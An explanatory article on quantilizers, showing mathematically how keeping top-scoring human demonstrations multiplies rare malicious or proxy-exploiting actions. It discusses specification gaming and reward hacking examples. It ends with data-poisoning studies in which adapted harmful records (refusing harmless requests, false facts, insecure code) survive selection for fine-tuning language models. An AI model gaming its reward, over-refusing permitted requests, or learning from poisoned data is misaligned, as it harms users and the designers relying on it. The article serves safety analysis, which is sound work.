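# How a quantilizer amplifies rare malicious demonstrations

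## What is a quantilizer, and why build one on human demonstrations?

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to limit how hard it optimizes. An ordinary maximizer looks for the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by score, keeps the top few per cent and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the design in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. The trusted distribution usually comes from human behaviour, because people doing ordinary work seldom cause disasters. But any large record of what people do will also contain some fraud and a good deal of corner-cutting, which the quantilizer can also select.

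### The trouble with maximizing a score

Designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy reward, which is a measurable score that only approximates the real goal. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of language models such as GPT-3. The company wanted helpful and factually accurate answers, but checking them takes careful human work, so it trained a second model to predict human preferences and used the predictions as the score. Goodhart's law is the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

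The adage holds because a score can be very good on average and still be bad to maximize. Suppose a score is accurate for 999 plans out of 1,000 and far too high for the remaining one. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the overrated one. A maximizer that compares all 1,000 plans will choose it every time, as long as the error is big enough to lift its score above the others.

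*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) recounts several cases in which an agent scored highly without doing anything useful for its designer. One agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to hit a single boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew very large legs and fell over, which counted as moving fast. When the stakes are higher, the score can leave out actual harm. Taylor's example is an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, which means harm from an action that the proxy reward does not count.

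*On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long tail, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. This is a reason to pay particular attention to rare actions, since an average over typical behaviour gives very little information about them.

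### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer uses a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action, and a proxy reward, which ranks the actions. It also uses a number q between 0 and 1, called the selected fraction. The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the top, adding up base probability until the total reaches q. The score at which it stops is called the cutoff. It then draws one action at random from those it has selected, in proportion to their base probabilities.

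An action a with base probability D(a) gets probability D(a)/q if it scores above the cutoff and zero if it scores below. An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability makes the total 1.

In this invented example, support desk staff handle tickets in four ways, and the proxy reward is the number of tickets closed per hour. The last four columns give the probability that a quantilizer picks each way.

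| Way of handling tickets | Closed per hour | q = 1 (base distribution) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a specialist | 4 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write a full answer | 6 | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapt a good template | 9 | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Close the ticket unread | 30 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

At q = 1, the agent keeps every action and imitates the staff. As q approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that the base distribution contains. If no member of staff would ever hack the ticket database to mark everything as closed, that action has base probability zero, and the quantilizer never takes it because zero divided by q is still zero. An unrestricted maximizer could take it. The introductory post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the choice of q as a matter of risk tolerance, since a smaller percentage makes the agent more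 effective and riskier.

MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's paper, presents quantilization as a way to make "satisficing" precise. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough and doesn't search for the best one. The usual objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the job, since the result would very likely be good enough. A quantilizer has some protection against this, because if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximizer would score.

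### Why human behaviour?

A quantilizer therefore needs a base distribution that the designer would be content to sample from directly. Nobody knows how to write one by hand for a task of any complexity. Human behaviour is the obvious substitute because it already exists and its average consequences are at least roughly familiar.

A base distribution built on human behaviour also carries information that the score lacks. In MIRI's example, a system that has to reduce cancer rates could do so by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A carelessly written score might rank that plan near the top. Human researchers would hardly ever propose it, so a quantilizer built on their behaviour would hardly ever pick it, even though nobody thought to rule it out. Carey therefore requires the designer to make sure that the demonstrations show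 any required behaviour the score omits.

In practice "human behaviour" can mean two fairly different things.

A quantilizer can be built from a finite set of recorded demonstrations. The agent sorts the recordings by proxy reward and imitates those in the top fraction. Carey built quantilizers this way for three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differs from the true goal. In Mountain Car (901 recorded runs), a car has to get out of a valley, and the proxy was how far right it stayed. In Hopper (3,835 runs), a robot has to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. In the Atari game Video Pinball (380 runs), the proxy was the ordinary game score. A player can run up that score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there, so Carey counted time spent on this trick as a hidden loss. For each task, he trained one imitator on all the runs, several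 quantilizers on the top-scoring portion, and one reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, to maximize the proxy.

In all three tasks, the maximizing agents gamed the proxy and did worse on the true goal than the quantilizers. The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. The theory offers a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, Video Pinball, while the only clear improvement over imitation was in Hopper.

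Part of the explanation may be that, as Carey points out, a recorded set is only a sample from the distribution the theory is about. Small values of q make this worse. One per cent of 3,835 runs is 38, but one per cent of 380 is about four. If one of those four is a bad example, it makes up a quarter of what the agent learns from.

The other option is a learned base policy, a model that imitates people and whose output probabilities serve as the base distribution. A language model trained on human text is the natural candidate. To quantilize, the agent draws many outputs from the model, scores them and returns one of the top fraction at random. Carey instead selected recordings first and trained afterwards. A learned policy can also respond to situations that no recording covers, which is nearly essential for most real tasks.

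The drawback is that the agent now stays close to a model of the people, and the model may not match them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for KL regularization, a related technique that penalizes an agent for departing from the action probabilities of a base policy. The paper describes the leading language models of the time as KL-regularized agents with a purely predictive base policy. It shows theoretically that when the base policy is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent, even if the trusted policy itself is fine. This result doesn't carry over directly to a quantilizer, which uses a hard cap instead of a penalty. The concern still applies, because a quantilizer on a learned policy can select an action that the model assigns some probability but that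 no demonstrator would have taken.

### What the cost bound promises

The main argument for quantilizers over other compromises between imitation and maximization is a bound that Taylor proved. If costs are never negative, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. In MIRI's summary, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

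The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are, or which actions carry them. Taylor also showed that, under the same cap on hidden cost, no other strategy achieves a higher expected proxy reward than quantilization.

Many obvious alternatives have no such cap. For instance, an agent could maximize the sum of the proxy reward and a bonus for acting like a human. Carey points out that such an agent still settles on one fixed action. When there is a continuum of possible actions, the base distribution gives each one probability zero, so the average hidden harm of the demonstrations doesn't limit how harmful the chosen action can be.

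The bound is relative, though, because it multiplies the average damage done by the demonstrators. If people doing some job cause one dollar of unseen damage per action on average, a 0.01-quantilizer on the same job may cause up to a hundred dollars per action on average. In Carey's analysis, k is the largest average hidden cost that the designer is prepared to assume in the demonstrations. If costs are never negative, the quantilizer's true performance is at least the average proxy reward of the actions it selects from, minus k/q. Lowering q raises both the average proxy reward and k/q, so stronger selection improves this guarantee only while the proxy reward rises by more than k/q does. The guarantee is useful only if k is small. MIRI concedes this, and says that the method "depends strongly" on how the designer specifies the distribution.

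### Demonstrations that are themselves harmful

*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect k to be small when the same teacher writes the reward function and demonstrates the task. Such a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. This reasoning is sensible for one careful person, but much weaker when the demonstrations come from thousands of strangers who had no part in writing the reward function, some of whom had their own reasons for acting as they did. Most large datasets of human behaviour are more like the second case.

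A harmful demonstration is a recorded human action that is malicious or that exploits the proxy reward against the designer's intent. The contamination rate ε is the share of the base distribution's probability that falls on such actions. Malice and exploitation should be treated separately because they have different causes and a designer would have to look for them in different ways.

Malicious demonstrations come from people who mean to do damage. A fraudster's transactions appear in the same payment records as everyone else's, and a saboteur who knows that a company is collecting demonstrations can contribute harmful ones. Malicious actions don't necessarily score well. Plain vandalism usually looks like poor work, so a ranking by proxy reward would put it at the bottom. Malicious demonstrations are dangerous when the harm itself raises the score, or when the contributor knows what the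 score measures and aims for a high one.

People can exploit the score without malice. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may drill pupils on last year's questions, a pinball player may trap the ball between the bumpers to win, and a support worker may close tickets unread to get home on time. People use these tactics because they raise the score, so the recordings tend to rank near the top, where they look like the work of star performers. Such tactics may also be common. If every demonstrator exploits the score as far as possible, the assumption that the average hidden cost is small fails before the quantilizer selects anything.

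The support desk has a contamination rate of 1 per cent. Suppose closing a ticket unread has a hidden cost of 1 and the other three ways of working have a hidden cost of 0. The expected hidden cost is then 0.01 under the base distribution, 0.1 under the 0.1-quantilizer, and 1 under the 0.01-quantilizer, which closes every ticket unread. The quantilizers' expected costs are exactly 10 and 100 times that of the base distribution, so Taylor's bound holds in both cases. It remains an open question how much the bound still protects against harm when a few of the demonstrations are harmful and score well.

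## How does keeping the top fraction multiply a rare harmful action?

The support desk quantilizers closed far more tickets without reading them than the staff did, though neither agent searched for this trick. Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer doesn't need to represent the weakness in a score, because keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common. For a quantilizer, simple arithmetic gives the size of this effect.

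### Rank, cut, renormalize

For example, a record might contain 10,000 human demonstrations, each with a base probability of 1 in 10,000. Ten are harmful, so the contamination rate ε is 0.1 per cent, and those ten have the highest proxy rewards. A designer builds a quantilizer on this record with q = 1 per cent.

The agent first ranks the demonstrations by proxy reward. Ranking doesn't change their probabilities, and afterward only the order matters. Wahi gives the example of a score that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no damage. Likewise, a harmful demonstration that barely clears the cutoff has its probability multiplied by the same factor as one that clears it by a wide margin.

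The agent then keeps the top 100 demonstrations and sets the probability of the other 9,900 to zero. Those 100 held only 1 per cent of the original probability, so the agent renormalizes by dividing each one's probability by 0.01, which makes the total 1 again. This raises the probability of each remaining demonstration from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the combined probability of the ten harmful ones from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

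Selection raises the harmful share entirely by removing benign demonstrations. Their number falls from 9,990 to 90, while the number of harmful ones stays the same.

Taylor's bound relies on the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, which Carey proves as a lemma. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action above the cutoff by q and gives those below it none, so only an action at the cutoff needs an argument. Let B be the total base probability of the actions ranked above it, and d its own base probability. Including this action brings the total up to q, so B + d is at least q. The actions above it receive B/q between them, which leaves 1 − B/q, or (q − B)/q, for the action at the cutoff. Since q − B is at most d, the action gets at most d/q.

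Every action above the cutoff reaches this cap, so it is not a rare worst case. The quantilizer gives the best-scoring actions all the probability that the cap permits and has none left for the rest, which is why no other rule with the same cap scores higher, as Taylor showed. A single harmful action therefore becomes 1/q times as likely if it is above the cutoff and is never chosen if it is below, though an action exactly at the cutoff may fall between these two outcomes.

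### From one action to a group

A group of harmful demonstrations can end up anywhere between those extremes, because some members may clear the cutoff while others don't. Let S_h be the survival rate of the harmful demonstrations, meaning the share of their base probability that scores above the cutoff, and let S_b be the same for the benign ones. (If the cutoff splits an action, only the part that the quantilizer keeps counts as surviving.)

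Harmful demonstrations start with probability ε, and ε·S_h of it survives. Benign demonstrations start with 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)·S_b survives. Together the survivors make up the selected fraction:

q = ε·S_h + (1 − ε)·S_b

Renormalizing divides everything by q, so the harmful share after selection is ε·S_h/q. Dividing that by the original share ε gives the amplification factor:

amplification factor = S_h/q

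The same identity holds wherever someone keeps the top-scoring part of a mixed pool. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) state it for the records that developers select to fine-tune language models.

The factor can't exceed 1/q, because a survival rate can't exceed 1, and it equals 1/q only if every harmful demonstration clears the cutoff. When S_h is below q, the factor is below 1 and selection shrinks the harmful share. By the first equation, q is a weighted average of the two survival rates, so S_h is above q exactly when it is above S_b. Selection therefore amplifies harm whenever harmful demonstrations survive at a higher rate than benign ones.

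This condition is weaker than it may sound, because a ranking can meet it while discarding most of the harmful demonstrations. Suppose q = 1 per cent and 5 per cent of the harmful demonstrations survive. The selection has discarded 95 per cent of them, but it has also discarded slightly more than 99 per cent of the benign ones, so the harmful share is five times what it was.

The harmful share of the selected fraction also can't exceed ε/q or 1, whichever is smaller. When ε is larger than q, at most q/ε of the harmful demonstrations fit into the selected fraction, which limits the amplification factor to 1/ε.

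The following table applies this to the 10,000 demonstrations. In the third column, all ten harmful demonstrations are at the top of the ranking, as before. In the fourth column, five exploit the score and rank at the top, while the other five are plain vandalism and rank near the bottom. In the last column, all ten are vandalism.

| Selected fraction q | Demonstrations kept | Harmful share if S_h = 1 | Harmful share if S_h = 0.5 | Harmful share if S_h = 0 |
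|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% (10 times) | 0.5% (5 times) | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% (100 times) | 5% (50 times) | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% (1,000 times) | 50% (500 times) | 0% |

(The top row shows the record before selection, where every demonstration survives and S_h is 1 in all three cases.)

With the same contamination rate and q, the same ten malicious demonstrations can determine all of the agent's behaviour or none of it, depending on whether they rank in the top fraction. At q = 0.1 per cent, the agent chooses from the top ten of 10,000 demonstrations, so if only five of the malicious ones rank that high, it still has a 50 per cent chance of choosing a harmful action. This probability is for a single decision, and an agent that selects again at every step of a task runs the risk each time.

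### Does stronger selection always make it worse?

In the table, lowering q reduces the harmful share only when the harmful demonstrations rank low, because the example puts high-scoring harmful demonstrations at the very top. Suppose instead that the ten harmful demonstrations rank 101st to 110th. With q = 10 per cent, they make up 10 of the 1,000 selected demonstrations, or 1 per cent. Their share rises to 5 per cent with q = 2 per cent, and to about 9 per cent with q = 1.1 per cent. At q = 1 per cent, the cutoff falls just above them and the harmful share drops to zero.

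Lowering q discards the lowest-scoring part of the quantilizer's selection. The harmful share of the selection rises if the discarded part contains proportionally fewer harmful demonstrations than the rest, and falls if it contains proportionally more. Ren and colleagues prove that the amplification factor never falls as selection gets stronger, provided that harmful records become steadily more common relative to benign ones as the score rises. A designer can't count on a lower q to reduce the harmful share, since placing the cutoff just above the harmful demonstrations requires knowing where they rank.

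The identity is exact for any finite record, but the contamination rate in the record may differ from the rate in the population that produced it. To illustrate with Carey's pinball data, suppose that 1 in 1,000 runs in the wider population of players was harmful, and that harmful runs always outscored the others. A sample of 380 runs would then contain no harmful run about 68 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases it would contain exactly one, which a 0.01-quantilizer would keep as one of its four runs.

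Averaged over many such samples, the harmful share is close to the 10 per cent that the formula gives for the population. But a designer has only one sample, and in one this small the share after selection would usually be either zero or a quarter, so the amplification is erratic as well as large.

### Best-of-N, the usual approximation

A learned base policy doesn't provide a finite list of actions to sort. The simplest substitute is best-of-N, which draws N outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer this way, with about 1/q draws from a model of human actions. For q = 1 per cent that means 100 draws, of which one, on average, comes from the top 1 per cent.

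The two procedures are similar, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines them as separate decision rules. An agent can follow the definition of a quantilizer more closely by estimating the cutoff from a large sample and then drawing outputs until one clears it.

Best-of-N with N = 1/q has the same cap as the quantilizer. It can return an action only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the action's base probability.

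If harmful actions always outscore benign ones, best-of-N returns a benign action only when all N draws are benign, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. The harmful share is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a more general formula for any ranking, assuming finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores. For an output y, let F be the base probability of an output that scores no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the base probability of one that scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. Summing this over a group of harmful outputs at the top of the ranking cancels the intermediate terms and leaves 1 − (1 − ε)^N again.

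| Contamination rate ε | Draws N | Quantilizer with q = 1/N | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |

The two agree closely while harmful draws are rare enough that a batch seldom contains more than one. They diverge as N approaches 1/ε. A batch then contains one harmful draw on average, but some contain two or three, of which the agent can return only one. About 37 per cent contain none, and from those the agent has to pick something benign.

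This makes best-of-N milder than a quantilizer when the harmful actions rank at the very top, but only for a fixed number of draws. At a contamination rate of 0.1 per cent, the harmful share passes one half at 693 draws and reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000. Wahi notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit in practice depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

For harmful actions just below the quantilizer's cutoff, best-of-N is the riskier method because it has no cutoff. When N is 100, about 37 per cent of batches contain nothing from the top 1 per cent, so the agent takes the best action from below it. A 0.01-quantilizer never selects the ten harmful demonstrations ranked 101st to 110th, but best-of-100 returns one of them about 3.5 per cent of the time, 35 times their base rate. Someone who replaces a quantilizer with best-of-N because it is simpler to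 run may therefore lose the quantilizer's exclusions.

### Distance from the base distribution is a poor warning sign

Engineers often use KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to judge how far selection has moved a system. Researchers commonly used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit and that the true divergence can be much smaller. With natural logarithms, the limit is about 3.6 for N = 100. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the top fraction q has a divergence of log(1/q), which is about 4.6 for the top 1 per cent.

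Neither figure depends on which demonstrations are harmful. In the 10,000-demonstration example, the 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of 4.6 whether the harmful share rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent or falls to zero. Limiting the divergence, like limiting 1/q, restricts how much selection can concentrate harm, but a designer can't learn from a small or familiar value whether the harmful share rose or fell. Wahi reaches a similar conclusion about reward hacking in general, that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to the system's ordinary behaviour.

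### The rotten apple

The usual intuition for why a quantilizer is safe comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. Someone who takes a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple will almost certainly get a good one. Similarly, a quantilizer picks at random among the good-enough options, so it should rarely pick an extreme one. An agent that optimizes as hard as possible might be choosing among only bad apples.

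Suppose the heap has 10,000 apples, one of them rotten, and a buyer keeps the 100 shiniest and takes one of those at random. If shine has nothing to do with rot, the rotten apple has a 1 in 100 chance of being kept and, if kept, a 1 in 100 chance of being taken. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000, the same as for a blind pick from the heap. If rot makes an apple dull, the risk is zero. The intuition holds in both cases.

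Now suppose the seller has waxed the rotten apple so that it is the shiniest of all. It is then certain to be among the 100, and the buyer has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. A maximizer, which always takes the shiniest apple, would get the rotten one every time, so the quantilizer is still far safer. But its risk is 100 times that of picking at random from the whole heap. Only the 99 sound apples that remain after the cut protect the buyer, so doubling the heap while still keeping 100 apples would not lower the risk.

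If ten rotten apples have been waxed and a buyer keeps only the ten shiniest, every apple the buyer keeps is rotten. According to the intuition, this happens only to an agent that optimizes as hard as possible, but it also happens to a quantilizer once q is no larger than the share of harmful actions at the top of the ranking. Demski and Garrabrant's mathematics allows for this. Their limit on how much a quantilizer overestimates its options comes from the case in which all of the overestimation falls on the options it selects, a case the apple image leaves out.

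They also warn that failure may come suddenly as a designer strengthens the selection. With the 10,000 demonstrations, this can happen even though the amplification factor grows steadily. Going from no selection to q = 10 per cent adds 0.9 percentage points to the harmful share, going from 10 to 1 per cent adds 9 points, and going from 1 to 0.1 per cent adds 90. If the harmful demonstrations score far above the others, the average proxy reward also climbs faster at each step. A designer who tunes q by watching the proxy reward would then see the largest improvement at the step that makes the agent entirely harmful.

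*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes more generally that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true of the guarantee, since the cap of 1/q rises as selection gets stronger, but not always of the harmful share. When harmful actions score badly, stronger selection raises the proxy reward and reduces harm.

One commenter on the post expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter fairly little, and worried more about a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with. The two concerns are hard to separate, because the harmful share is the contamination rate multiplied by the amplification factor. A contamination rate of 0.1 per cent may be tolerable in an agent that only imitates people but not in one that keeps the top 1 per cent of what they do. The amplification depends on whether a high proxy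 reward reflects real quality or only the appearance of it. Ren and colleagues found that the same kind of harmful record can be amplified under one scoring method and diluted under another.

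## When does a flawed proxy put harmful demonstrations at the top?

A score can track quality closely and still rank the worst action first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability and a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

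| Answer | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This is a good proxy by the usual tests. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, and if a tester draws two different answers from the model, the better one scores higher about 92 per cent of the time. But the third answer has the highest score and is the least acceptable.

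With q = 2 per cent, the third answer fills the whole selected fraction, so a quantilizer returns it every time.

| Selected fraction q | Share of the third answer | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Mild selection helps here because it removes the mediocre second answer. Below about q = 6.4 per cent, the quantilizer does worse than plain imitation, even though the average proxy reward keeps rising as q falls.

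Gans wrote the example about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards high scores while penalizing departures from its original behaviour. That method responds to the size of the score difference, and the third answer leads the first by only 0.02. The third answer therefore becomes as common as the first only when the penalty weight falls to about 0.006. A quantilizer gives the third answer the full amplification of 1/q however small its lead.

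### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Average accuracy weights each action by how often it occurs, so mistakes about the few actions at the top of a ranking lower it only slightly. In the earlier record of 10,000 demonstrations, ten harmful ones outranked everything else. A score that made only this mistake would still order about 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly, but a 0.001-quantilizer using it would choose only harmful actions.

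Ranking errors affect a quantilizer only when they move an action across the cutoff. Misordering demonstrations within the bottom 90 per cent has no effect on a 0.01-quantilizer. Neither does misordering them within the top 1 per cent, because the agent ignores the order among the actions it has selected. Average accuracy combines these harmless errors with the ones that change which actions are selected.

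Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training language models, argues that the result depends largely on the proxy's accuracy in the high-reward region. In its analysis, the penalty for proxy errors grows exponentially towards the high end of the reward scale. A proxy that is wrong there may look acceptable while the model stays close to its starting point, but the model's performance collapses as it moves further away.

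Rare errors are more dangerous under some methods than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies policy gradient, the standard way of training language models by reinforcement. Each output influences the training in proportion to its own probability, so a wrong score on a very improbable output hardly changes the result. The proof covers a simplified model and a fixed amount of training, and the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training goes on. A quantilizer gives no such protection because it compares a rare action with the others however improbable it is, so an error that is harmless in a short training run can be the worst kind for a quantilizer.

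A proxy can also put harmful actions at the top when they score worse on average, if their scores vary more. For instance, many attempts at fraud earn nothing, but a few succeed and outscore all honest work. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this effect in best-of-N sampling when the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, drawing more samples first improves accuracy and eventually ruins it.

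The same comparison gives an exact turning point for a quantilizer. Let benign scores have mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b, and harmful scores a lower mean μ_h and a larger standard deviation σ_h. The two groups survive at equal rates when the cutoff is the same number of standard deviations, z, above both means:

z = (μ_b − μ_h) / (σ_h − σ_b)

Suppose 1 per cent of the demonstrations are harmful, and proxy scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for harmless demonstrations, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for harmful ones. Then z is 2, because a score of 3 is two standard deviations above both means, and about 2.3 per cent of each group scores higher than that. Keeping the top half of demonstrations (q = 50 per cent) roughly halves the harmful share. At q = 2.3 per cent the harmful share is 1 per cent again, and at q = 0.14 per cent it is 2.8 times the original.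 A designer who tested this proxy only with mild selection would conclude that it filters out harmful demonstrations.

### The direct test: Carey's human demonstrations

Carey ran the most direct test of quantilization on human demonstrations. His results on three tasks depended heavily on whether people had already found the exploit. The experimenter played the Mountain Car runs by hand, and Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours. The Video Pinball runs came from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset of human play.

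| Task | Recorded runs | Proxy reward | What the maximizing agent did | Proxy reward as q fell | Quantilizers compared with imitation on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Rose | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Rose | Clearly better at q = 0.01, little different otherwise |
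| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | No clear trend | Somewhat worse |

Carey says in his methods that q ranges from 0.125 to 0.5, but he reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

In Hopper, human players whose hopper leaned forward tended to perform well. The maximizing agent leaned so far that it fell over, but the human runs that scored best on the proxy were mostly good, so selecting them helped. A flawed proxy does little damage if the base distribution contains few of the actions that exploit it.

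The opposite may have happened in Mountain Car. The car earns proxy reward for every moment it spends on the right, so a player who lingers there can outscore one who drives straight to the finish. If some players lingered, the top fraction would contain slow runs, which would explain why the quantilizers did worse than the imitator. Carey doesn't report whether this happened.

Video Pinball comes closest to the problem of harmful demonstrations, because human players can also use the bumper trick that causes its hidden cost. Carey defined this cost as the proportion of time the ball spends between the bumpers, multiplied by a weight for how much the designer minds. A hand-written function detected when the ball was there.

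Carey found no clear trend in the hidden cost as q fell. If the players who used the trick also had the highest scores, the cost should have risen, by a factor of up to 1/q.

This is weak evidence against amplification. Carey doesn't report what share of players used the trick or where they ranked, so nobody can calculate an amplification factor from his results. If none of the 380 runs relied on the trick, the quantilizer could not have amplified it.

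The sample was also very small for this purpose. The four values of q leave about 190, 95, 38 and 4 recordings. If four players had relied on the trick and held the top four places, their share would rise from 1 per cent in the full record to 2, 4, 11 and 100 per cent. If they had ranked fifth to eighth instead, it would rise to 11 per cent and then drop to zero. Averaging over the five training runs wouldn't remove this dependence on rank, since they appear to use the same recordings.

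Imitation error could also have hidden an effect. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the selected runs, and he warns that they only approximate the quantilizer in the theory. To keep the ball trapped, a player has to nudge the table repeatedly at the right moments. A network that had learned the trick imperfectly would soon lose the ball, so the measured hidden cost would be low even if every selected player had used the trick. Even the game score, which selection acted on directly, showed no clear trend as q fell, so the networks probably failed to learn what set the best runs apart.

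### Two studies of training data

The clearest measurements come from the related problem of choosing data to fine-tune a language model. Developers often have more example records than they want to use, so they score every record and train on the top k. In October 2026, two research groups reported the results of planting harmful records in such pools of examples.

These systems select training data rather than actions to take, so they are not quantilizers. Survival rates and amplification factors mean the same thing in both settings, but the selected items are used differently. A quantilizer draws one of the selected actions and takes it, so its probability of doing harm is the harmful share of the selection. A fine-tuned model learns from all the selected records together, and its harmfulness need not be proportional to their harmful share.

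Ren and colleagues mixed harmful records into Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions with GPT-4's answers. They tested three kinds of harm, or payloads: refusing harmless requests, stating false facts, and writing insecure code. In their scenario, suppliers wrote the harmful records to score well. Among the selectors, IFD scores records by difficulty, while DEITA and AlpaGasus score them by quality.

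The factors in the next table all come from selecting the top 15 per cent, so none can exceed 1/0.15, or 6.67. Multiplying a factor by 0.15 gives the survival rate.

| Payload | Selector | Amplification factor | Survival rate | Effect on the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | 91% | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | 14% | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
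| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | 55% | Truthfulness score fell by 0.072 |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | 3% | Truthfulness score fell by 0.003 |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 100% | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0% | No model trained |

The insecure-code pool had 1,488 records, 93 of them harmful, and the selection budget was 223 records. DEITA kept all 93, which raised the harmful share from 6.25 per cent of the pool to 42 per cent of the selection, the highest share possible with that budget. IFD kept none of them. The results reversed for the refusal payload, where IFD amplified the harmful records and DEITA diluted them slightly.

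Ren and colleagues also report factors of 7.04, 10.78 and 12.81. These are higher than a budget of 15 per cent allows because they come from selecting the top 5 per cent, where the ceiling is 20. Lowering the contamination rate from 10 to 0.5 per cent in those runs raised the factor from 7.04 to 12.81, because the harmful records were then few enough to all fit in the selection. The harmful share of the selected records still fell from about 70 per cent to about 6 per cent, so a larger factor does not always mean a worse outcome.

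Most of the amplification came from adapting the records to score well with the selector. Unadapted refusal records had a factor of 1.21 under IFD and 0.27 under DEITA, compared with 6.07 and 0.93 for adapted ones. Under LESS, a selector that estimates each record's influence on training, a simpler attack that ignored the selector had a factor of 1.85, compared with 5.18 for adapted records. The unadapted figures may be a better guide to people who do harm without trying to score well, but they cover only one payload.

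The trained models' behaviour supports the idea that selection caused the harm. In one set of refusal runs, the model trained on the selected data refused 19 per cent of harmless requests. Choosing the same number of records at random from the same pool reduced the amplification factor to 1.11 and refusals to 1 per cent. For false facts, Ren and colleagues compared 200 harmful records chosen by IFD with 200 chosen at random, in training sets of equal size. The two models had identical truthfulness scores. Each was trained only once, but the result suggests that the selected records were no more potent than the others, and that selection did harm by including more harmful records.

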